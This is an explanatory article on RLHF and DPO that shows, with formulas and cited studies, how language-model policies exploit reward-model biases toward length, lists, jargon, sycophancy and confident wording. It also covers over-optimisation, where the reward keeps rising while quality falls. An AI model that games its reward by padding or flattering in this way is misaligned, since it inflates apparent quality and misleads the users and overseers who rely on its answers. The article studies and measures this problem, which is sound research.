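# How language models exploit stylistic biases in reward models

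## What a reward model is and how a policy is trained on it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a prompt. The score is an imperfect measure of answer quality, and one known fault is that it rewards stylistic features such as length, bullet points, flattery and confident wording too much. Training on such a score teaches the policy to use these features whether or not its answers improve.

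Suppose a user asks why bread dough has to rest after kneading. A plain answer explains in two sentences that kneading tightens the gluten and that resting relaxes it, so the dough stretches instead of springing back. A padded answer praises the question, gives the same explanation as bullet points under a bold heading, repeats it in a summary and wishes the reader happy baking. A reader learns the same from both. If the reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the padded answer 3, training on those scores makes padded answers more probable. The policy will probably also pad its answers to other questions, because the same network weights produce every answer. If padding earns extra points on other subjects too, it is an easier way to raise the score than knowing more about any of them.

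### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected these choices. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two possible answers at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. They could also mark how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, using only which answer was preferred. People often disagree on such choices. When Anthropic's researchers labelled a sample of pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

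A model of this kind of data therefore has to deal in probabilities, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives 50%. A gap of 2, as in the bread example, gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 88%, so scores of 3 and 1 imply that about 88 in 100 annotators would pick the padded answer. By Bai and colleagues' conversion, the same gap is worth roughly 350 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The formula alone can't show whether the prediction is calibrated, meaning whether people would actually choose the padded answer about that often.

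To fit the scores, developers usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions and add a final layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the weights to minimise a loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

averaged over all the comparisons. A pair with a gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, a tie costs 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Training thus pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down, hardest where the present ordering is wrong. The only inputs are the two texts and the fact that one of them won. No term in the loss separates an answer that won by being correct from one that won by looking tidy.

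The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt about bread would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. An answer about tax that scores 7 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about bread that scores 3, because training never compared answers to different prompts. Researchers who want to compare scores across reward models have to choose a zero point themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's scores so that the untrained policy's answers averaged 0.

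### Raising the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model's weights. The developer samples n answers to a prompt from the reference policy (the model before any reinforcement learning), scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose the reference policy pads one answer in ten, and every padded answer outscores every plain one. With 16 samples, a number Bai and colleagues often used, the chance that at least one is padded is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Selection therefore raises the share of padded answers from 10% to about 81%.

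The usual measure of how far the distribution has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 16 draws and only about 10 nats for the 60,000 draws of their largest experiment.

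Reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Left alone it can carry the policy a very long way, so developers normally subtract a KL penalty and maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

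where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the price of each nat of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

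The optimal policy's probability for an answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Dividing by Z(x) also cancels any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, so the policy, like the reward model's loss, depends only on differences between rewards.

For any two answers, Z(x) cancels, and their odds change by a factor of exp(gap/β). In the bread example, the reference policy gives nine plain answers for each padded one, and the gap is 2. With β at 1, the factor is about 7.4, and the share of padded answers rises from 10% to 45%. With β at 0.5, the factor is 55 and the share is 86%. With β at 0.1, the factor is nearly 500 million, and the policy almost never gives the plain answer. The reward model is the same in all three cases, but a small β weakens the penalty for departing from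 the reference policy, so even a modest difference in score puts almost all the probability on the top-scoring answers.

The same formula favours style over substance because it multiplies the reference policy's existing probabilities, and padding is already common. Suppose an unusually insightful answer scores 4 points above the plain one, but the reference policy produces it only once in 100,000 attempts. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces it about once in 3,000 attempts, while padded answers, which score only 2 points above the plain one, make up nearly half of the output.

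Actual training runs stop well short of this optimum, whose Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and takes far too much computation to calculate. The result therefore depends on the number of training steps as well as β. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the answers at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. How far the policy should move depends on the preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in an idealised model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore justifies at most about 2.3 extra nats of KL, a small increase for the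 added cost.

### Style exploitation, over-optimisation and overfitting

True quality is what the reward model's score is supposed to measure. Experimenters approximate it with human judgement, a stronger reward model or factual accuracy. Style exploitation occurs when a policy gains reward from a style feature (a surface property such as length, lists, agreement or expressed confidence) without a matching gain in true quality. Over-optimisation is continuing to train once true quality has started to fall, even though the reward is still rising.

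A reward model can have a bias that no policy has yet exploited. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the prompt asked how the US presidential election works. Their reward models strongly favoured a fluent, detailed answer with wrong figures for the electoral college over an honest admission of not knowing. But Anthropic's researchers had written the fluent answer by hand, so the example doesn't show a policy exploiting the bias. The answer was also probably out of distribution, meaning unlike the model-written answers the reward models were trained on.

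Exploiting a style and over-optimisation do not always occur together. A policy that pads every answer while staying accurate is exploiting a style, but it has over-optimised only if the padding makes the answers worse. Conversely, *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores them highly, which is over-optimisation that has little to do with style. In practice, symptoms of both often appear together. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with PPO on the raw score. Its answers more than doubled in average length, and a separate judge model preferred them to the starting model's answers in fewer than 1% of comparisons, a result that length alone is unlikely to explain.

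Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward is a poor measure of what training was meant to improve. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal this problem.

A second reward model may reveal, to some extent, when a policy is exploiting errors in the reward model it is trained against. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one while tracking its score on the other. The two scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. This check catches errors specific to one half of the data. But if the annotators for both halves preferred padded answers, both scores would rise together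 and the check would miss the padding.

The same limit applies to the experiments that measure over-optimisation most precisely. Gao and colleagues, and later Aouad and colleagues, used a large reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the truth, so any bias towards padding in that model counted as quality. More comparisons helped in both sets of experiments. But if human annotators overrate padding, more of their comparisons would mostly make the reward model reproduce that bias more exactly.

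### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the formula for the optimal policy backwards. If the optimal policy follows from the reward, then the reward can be read off the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted. Substituting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry loss lets the language model train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or newly sampled answers. The implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. In the bread example at β = 1, a policy that has gone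 from padding 10% of its answers to padding 45% has an implicit reward gap of 2 in favour of padding. DPO therefore removes the separate reward model but not the bias in the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also persists, even when the objective includes a correction for length.

Other developers keep a separate scorer but replace the trained reward model with a language model that grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the basic version, in which this judge scores each criterion and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The policy then trains on the same KL-penalised objective as before. In one variant in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge reads the whole rubric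 and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. These ratings do not come from a Bradley-Terry fit, so the 2-point gap between a 7 and a 5 cannot be converted into an 88% chance that the higher-rated answer is preferred, as a gap of 2 was earlier.

Written criteria make it easier to see what the reward is for, but the reward still depends a good deal on which judge applies them. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that writes research reports and gets most of its reward from a judge trained for that purpose. For criteria that describe something desirable, the developers counted "partially satisfied" as a failure, because strong models and human experts agreed least about that grade. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on rubric rewards from five different judges, and changing only the judge made the results vary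 substantially.

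## How preference data teaches a reward model to reward style

Because a comparison records only which answer won, a reward model can learn to reward a style in three ways. Annotators may like the style itself. They may care only about content, but the answers with better content tend to have that style. Or the winning answers may have both better content and the preferred style so regularly that it is impossible to tell from the comparisons which mattered, and the reward model may happen to learn the style. In each case, a padded answer gets a higher score. Annotators who reward padding by mistake need better instructions or more time, but better instructions won't help if they chose correctly and the good answers tended to be padded.

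### Annotators who like the style

Developers sometimes ask annotators to favour a particular style. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a preference dataset, were asked to favour the better-formatted answer when the prompt didn't specify a format. The guideline covers formatting that suits the answer, such as an itinerary split by day, so an annotator who follows it is not making a mistake. But a reward model trained on many such choices can learn to reward formatting whether or not it suits the answer.

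Annotators would probably reject some of their other preferences if someone pointed them out. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that this changed how many factual errors annotators perceived. An annotator who misses an error because the answer sounds assertive still believes they chose the more accurate answer.

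Machine judges also have stylistic preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, then reversed the order once A had bold text or a list. In one, both answers solved a maths problem correctly, but B was more rigorous. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the reversal happens. When developers use such a judge to label comparisons, its preferences enter the data in the same form as a person's.

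A reward model may also learn to reward the style of particular language models whose answers are common in preference data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds correlations between reward and the style of models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. On average, the effect accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how answers rank, but it reaches 4% to 16% for individual models.

### Style that accompanies better content

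Preferred answers often look different from rejected ones, for more than one possible reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that its preferred answers are longer and have more headings. It suggests that longer answers may contain more relevant information and that formatted text may simply look better. *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimates that length statistically accounts for about 66% of human raters' advantage over chance, but notes that this isn't necessarily a bias, because the better answers may also be longer.

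*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines votes on Compar:IA, a French site where people choose between the answers of two language models. Models that use more bold text, lists and headers tend to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but the link depends on which models are competing. Among the weakest models, a one standard deviation increase in list use was associated with 13.8% higher odds of winning. Among the strongest, it was associated with 5.4% lower odds. If voters had a fixed preference for lists, it should appear in both groups, so part of the association probably comes from other differences between weak models that use lists and those that don't. Bold text was associated with better odds in every group.

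A small regression illustrates why a reward model would use a correlation between style and quality even if nobody cared about style. The regression doesn't describe any real reward model. Let q be an answer's quality and s the amount of some style feature, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Annotators judge by q alone. The reward model gets a noisy measure of quality, x = q + noise, where the noise has variance τ² and is unrelated to q and s. The noise represents whatever the model can't infer from the text, such as whether a date is right.

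The reward model predicts q by a weighted sum, a·x + b·s. The weights with the smallest average squared error leave an error that is uncorrelated with both x and s, which gives two equations:

a(1 + τ²) + bρ = 1

aρ + b = ρ

Their solution is

a = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + τ² − ρ²)

b = ρτ² / (1 + τ² − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.3 and τ² = 1, the quality signal has a weight of about 0.48 and style about 0.16, even though style has no effect of its own.

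Including the style term makes the predictor more accurate on this data, lowering the best achievable mean squared error from 0.50 to about 0.48. The predictor's scores also match the average difference in quality. Answers with one extra standard deviation of style are on average 0.3 better, and the predictor scores them 0.3 higher. About half of that increase comes through the quality signal and half through the style term.

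Suppose someone adds one standard deviation of style to an answer without changing its content. The score rises by 0.16, although the answer is no better. Three standard deviations of added style raise the score by 0.47, about as much as one standard deviation of real improvement. The weights are right for estimating an answer's quality from its style, but not for estimating how much a change in style improves the answer. Reinforcement learning depends on the second estimate, because the policy can change the style. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) attributes reward hacking to this gap between observing a feature and setting it.

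In these formulas, style gets no weight when τ² is 0, meaning that quality is perfectly visible, and its weight approaches ρ as τ² grows. A reward model can therefore be expected to rely on style most where it is worst at judging content. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because neither formula depends on the number of comparisons.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, and assume training changes the scores only slightly. The weight on style then has two sources: a higher average level of the style in winning answers, and a correlation between the style and the features that make an answer good. They show that if either is present, style "generically" gets a nonzero weight, however many comparisons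 there are.

The two contributions have opposite signs in their formula, and they cancel if the features that make an answer good are fully visible, the score gaps are small, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula on those features alone. Training then fits the same formula that produced the choices, and recovers it. The reward model therefore gives weight to style only if something disrupts this match, such as noise in the observed quality, as in the regression.

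Their experiments support the claim about more data, at least in artificial settings. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, their post about the paper, describes a small neural network trained on comparisons in which irrelevant features correlated with the right choice. On a test that reversed those correlations, its accuracy was about 25% whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. They also trained a small Llama model to recommend hotels, using data in which details such as the street number had a 0.99 correlation with the hotel's true value. The model chose correctly 92% of the time while that pattern held, 74% once the researchers removed it and 64% once they reversed it. That correlation is far stronger than any likely between bullet points and quality, so these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy would drop with ordinary preference data.

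The correlation ρ is specific to a dataset. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) separates attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy, from those that merely correlate with it, and notes that these correlations can vary from one round of data collection to the next. One source of them is which users ask which questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that developers often collect comparisons without controlling who submits which prompts, so the type of prompt is correlated with the user's aims. If programmers ask most of the technical questions and also prefer terse answers, it's impossible to tell from the data whether terseness suits technical questions or programmers.

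### Comparisons that fit more than one explanation

In the regression, the data determine a single best pair of weights unless ρ is 1 and τ² is 0. In that case, quality and style are equal in every example, both formulas become 0/0, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well.

To return to the bread question, suppose that in every comparison about baking, the winning answer explained gluten correctly and used bullet points, while the losing answer did neither. A reward model that counted bullet points would have the same loss as one that checked the explanation. In real data, formatting and correctness never coincide this perfectly across all subjects, but a narrow subject may have few comparisons in which the better answer had plainer formatting.

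When the preference data don't determine which features a reward model learns to reward, the language model it was built on does. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) argues that a reward model can inherit signals from that language model that are irrelevant to preference. Bullet points and length are easy to detect from the language model's representations. The correctness of an explanation is presumably harder to detect, so the reward model can learn to reward style more easily.

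Held-out comparisons won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same coincidences as the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) demonstrates this on control tasks such as scratching an itch. Reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons did about as well on new comparisons as on the training ones. Policies that maximised the learned reward did very badly at the actual task, yet the learned reward scored them above policies trained on the true reward. Reward models that agree on the data can therefore differ outside it, which matters more as training moves the policy away from that data.

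### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing only the style of an answer and measuring the effect on both the reward model's score and people's choices. Yang and colleagues write that, ideally, the reward should not depend on features that don't affect quality. Testing this requires counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one style feature.

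Language models can write such pairs, but they tend to correct other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening letter. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, which makes it look as though an opening vowel lowers the reward by two points.

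The researchers correct for this by rewriting the answer a second time, back to its original state, and comparing the two rewrites. The same review scored −5.6 again when they restored its vowel, so the missing vowel had not affected the score. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so its effect cancels out. Across the dataset, this method gave an effect near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the simpler comparisons drifted away from zero. When they applied the method to published reward models, the apparent effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested.

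The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the feature under test. Typo correction satisfies the first assumption, since GPT-4o corrects typos whatever else it is changing. The first assumption may fail when the feature is length, because a model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The two versions can then differ in content as well as length.

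### Five features, scored by reward models and judged by people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the double rewrite to five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness they used questions about language-processing research. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to amplify the feature, then rewrote it again to reduce the feature.

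They scored both rewrites with four open reward models, built on Gemma and Llama models of 2 to 27 billion parameters and all trained on the Skywork collection of comparisons. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Paid participants judged four of the features, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed expert knowledge. The vagueness result is therefore open to the objection that the judges knew what the study was looking for.

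Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this miscalibration, although it compares verdicts and not probabilities. The features differ a great deal:

| Feature | Reward models favoured the amplified version | People favoured it | Unanimous human votes | Change in disagreement after retraining, in points (95% interval) |
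|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 42% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 22% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 57% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The unanimity figures follow from the agreement rates the researchers report, which count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting at random between two options would be unanimous 25% of the time, and the judges were unanimous no more often than that on length or sycophancy. When a reward model disagrees with the majority on either of these, the model may be wrong, or the majority may be mostly chance. The human judgments of vagueness are much more consistent, if one accepts the researchers as judges,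 and those of jargon are somewhat more consistent than chance.

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was labeled the better one 54.4% of the time. The researchers describe these labels as human choices, but Skywork combines several datasets, and some of its labels may come from machines.

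Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured how well each feature predicted preference in the counterfactual pairs. Reward models generally gave higher scores to responses with more of a feature (average correlation +0.36), while people mildly preferred less of it (average correlation −0.12). The researchers conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

The signs support that conclusion better than the sizes do, because both this correlation and the percentages in the table record only which version scored higher, not by how much. If a reward model gave every list a bonus of 0.64 points, the Bradley-Terry formula would imply a 65.5% chance of the list winning. But if nothing else differed between the two versions, the list would score higher in 100% of pairs, even if that bonus matched human preferences exactly. A high percentage therefore shows that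 the reward model's preference is consistent, but the actual score gaps are needed to show that it is too strong.

Jargon differs from structure. Jargon-heavy answers won slightly more than half the time in the training data, but when people saw jargon added to an otherwise similar answer, they chose it only 20.9% of the time. We would expect this if jargon had accompanied expertise in the training data. Another possible reason, which Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, is that a feature is more noticeable once isolated. Their sample rewrite also turns "healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis", which is heavier jargon than most real answers contain. The judges may also have been less expert than the people who labelled the original data.

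People and reward models both favoured the structured version in the great majority of pairs, and they disagreed in only about 13% of them. Much of that agreement comes from how often both favoured structure, since two judges who each picked the structured version at random 89.5% of the time would disagree in 19% of pairs. Still, people also favoured the feature that the reward models favoured most strongly. The most likely explanation in this case is that annotators like the style.

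The pairs may differ in more than the feature they are meant to isolate. The sample rewrite for length adds facts, including a recommended 30 minutes of exercise a day. The sample vague answer is also arranged as labelled points, so its structure changed along with its specificity. The instruction printed for the second structure rewrite is to remove flattery, not lists. This is probably a copying error in the appendix, but if the researchers used that instruction, the structure pairs differed in something other than structure.

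Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the preferences by retraining. They took comparisons in which neither answer showed a feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Retraining with 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each feature reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, hardly changed.

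Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness, the only two features whose intervals exclude zero. Disagreement rose slightly on structure and sycophancy, though by no more than chance could explain. It may have risen because every new pair has the feature on the losing side, which teaches the reward model that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. This helps where reward models favored a feature more than people did, but where the two already agreed, as on lists, it pushes the reward model away from a preference that people hold.

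### When a style preference is an error

Moya and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. The human votes contradict this for lists. But they also define a spurious feature as one that should not determine the policy's behaviour, even if it influences annotators. Under that definition, someone has to decide which features ought to matter, because the comparisons only show which answers people preferred. *What Wins a Vote?* has the same problem. Correcting ratings for formatting removes a bias if formatting sways voters regardless of content, but it removes useful information if clear structure is part of a better answer.

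One reasonable standard is what annotators would choose if they took more care. A commenter on the post by Moya and colleagues distinguishes answers that look good when the annotator makes little effort from those that look good when the annotator makes more, and expects the more careful judgments to match real quality more closely. A preference for a confident answer that hides a factual error fails this test, because an annotator who looked up the fact would change their vote. A preference for a vague answer that seems comprehensive until someone tries to use it also fails. A preference for a list may well survive, since readers can sometimes find the right step faster in a list.

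Readers may not all share a preference, even one that survives careful thought. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that annotators agreed less about which text had the better style (an agreement ratio of 0.641) than about which had the better content (0.779). In the counterfactual pairs, fewer than half of the votes on structure were unanimous. A reward model that gives a response the same score for every reader has to reflect the majority's preference, so its bonus for lists is wrong for everyone else.

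A reward model can also err by applying a shared preference too widely. People who like an itinerary split by day may not want an argument broken into bullet points, yet a reward model that has learned a general bonus for structure will reward both. Annotators also judge only one pair at a time. Picking a list in one comparison doesn't mean an annotator wants every answer to be a list, but a policy trained on the resulting score may still produce one every time.

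## Length and list formatting

Researchers have measured the effect of length on trained policies in more detail than that of any other style feature. Researchers on earlier RLHF projects had noticed that answers grew longer during training and mostly attributed this to PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from the added length.

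### Longer answers, and better answers of the same length

In experiments that trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons, PPO lengthened the policy's answers on all three. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the winning answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, and the losing reply came from a prompt that asked for something worse, such as an unhelpful answer.

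To separate the effect of length from everything else, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. They then averaged these changes, weighting larger groups more heavily. Suppose 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training. A policy that moves from 100 tokens to 200 gains one point of reward, but its gain at equal length is zero.

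| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the most striking figure but one of the least reliable, because few answers after training were as short as the starting model's, so few groups contained answers from both models. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%, but the total gain in reward was only 0.20. The 53% for Stack is probably too high to generalize to other settings, because answers were limited to about 256 tokens and the trained policy's average was already at that limit, so it had little more to gain from length.

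A gain in reward at equal length isn't necessarily a gain in quality, because it includes the effect of every other feature that the reward model scores highly. The trained policy added bold headings in two of the three sample answers that the researchers print for Stack.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then threw away the reward model and ran PPO with a score that depends only on the number of tokens:

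reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The score is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. For WebGPT they set L to 156, so an answer of 78 tokens earned 0.5 whatever it said. They kept the KL penalty. A panel of language models that imitates human annotators then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts:

| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
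|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about two points, so the learned reward model did no better than a token count on any of the three datasets. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still cites this as the clearest example of an apparent gain in quality that is mostly a gain in length.

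The last two rows of the table suggest that the judges didn't simply prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues propose that the KL penalty discourages repetitive text, so a policy that has to reach a target length learns to describe things more fully. If so, rewarding length alone can still improve content. The experiment can't confirm this, because the judges were language models that may have had a length bias of their own, and no people compared the answers.

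### Attempts to stop the growth

The researchers tried four changes to PPO: tripling the weight of the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards in each batch, subtracting a penalty for length, and dropping long answers from training. In some settings, the reward failed to rise. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and dropping long answers worked only on WebGPT. Where training worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than under standard PPO.

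On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred these shorter answers to those of standard PPO 49% of the time. This suggests that much of the extra length was useless, since the longer answers had almost no advantage even with judges that may favour length.

Changing the preference data had more effect, but only on some datasets. Always choosing the longer answer would agree with the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the policy's answers then shrank to 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy on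 new comparisons also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

Another method added preference pairs in which the preferred response answers the question and the rejected one answers a different question. This reduced the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, but the policies' answers still got longer.

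Balancing may fail because a reward model learns little from most comparisons. When Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training, the score gap stayed near zero for most of them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, sometimes even though annotators had preferred the shorter one. A small set of easy, length-biased pairs may therefore strongly influence what the reward model learns.

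Whether PPO lengthens answers depends on which answers win the comparisons used to train the reward model. The researchers also trained a reward model on comparisons about harmlessness, which short refusals often win. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO on those scores did not make the answers longer.

All of these figures come from small models trained in 2023. Reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate in the same settings, but this range of sizes is narrow, and much larger models may behave differently.

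### Longer answers without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it lengthens answers too. In Singhal and colleagues' three settings, it raised the average length from 100 tokens to 164, from 203 to 248 and from 59 to 68. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect more closely with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and two datasets, one of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and one of summaries of Reddit posts.

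The preferred answers in this data were longer than the rejected ones by just 5% in the dialogues (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and 8% in the summaries (37.9 against 35.2). The trained policies' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the lengths in the data. They were longest when β was small, as one would expect if longer answers receive more implicit reward and a smaller β lets the policy move further towards them.

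Park and colleagues trace the growth in length to answers unlike those in the training data. They computed the implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), for answers in the dataset and found little or no correlation with length. For answers the trained policy wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward.

Some of that correlation would probably appear in any policy trained this way. The logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The policy tends to sample tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference policy does, so each token adds a positive amount on average (the average is a KL divergence, which is never negative). Longer answers therefore tend to have larger sums, even if the policy learned nothing about length. For this reason, the doubled answers are better evidence of exploitation than the 30% to 46%.

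Park and colleagues also added a penalty of α per token to the objective. In the DPO loss, this gives less weight to pairs in which the longer answer won and more to pairs in which the shorter one did. On the dialogue data, standard DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked there. With the penalty, the win rate improved throughout training and ended higher than standard DPO's, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, which makes this a hard test for the shorter ones.

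A large β also keeps answers short, but it limits useful changes as well as padding. At the same average length, policies with a small β and a length penalty beat policies with a large β and no length penalty by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

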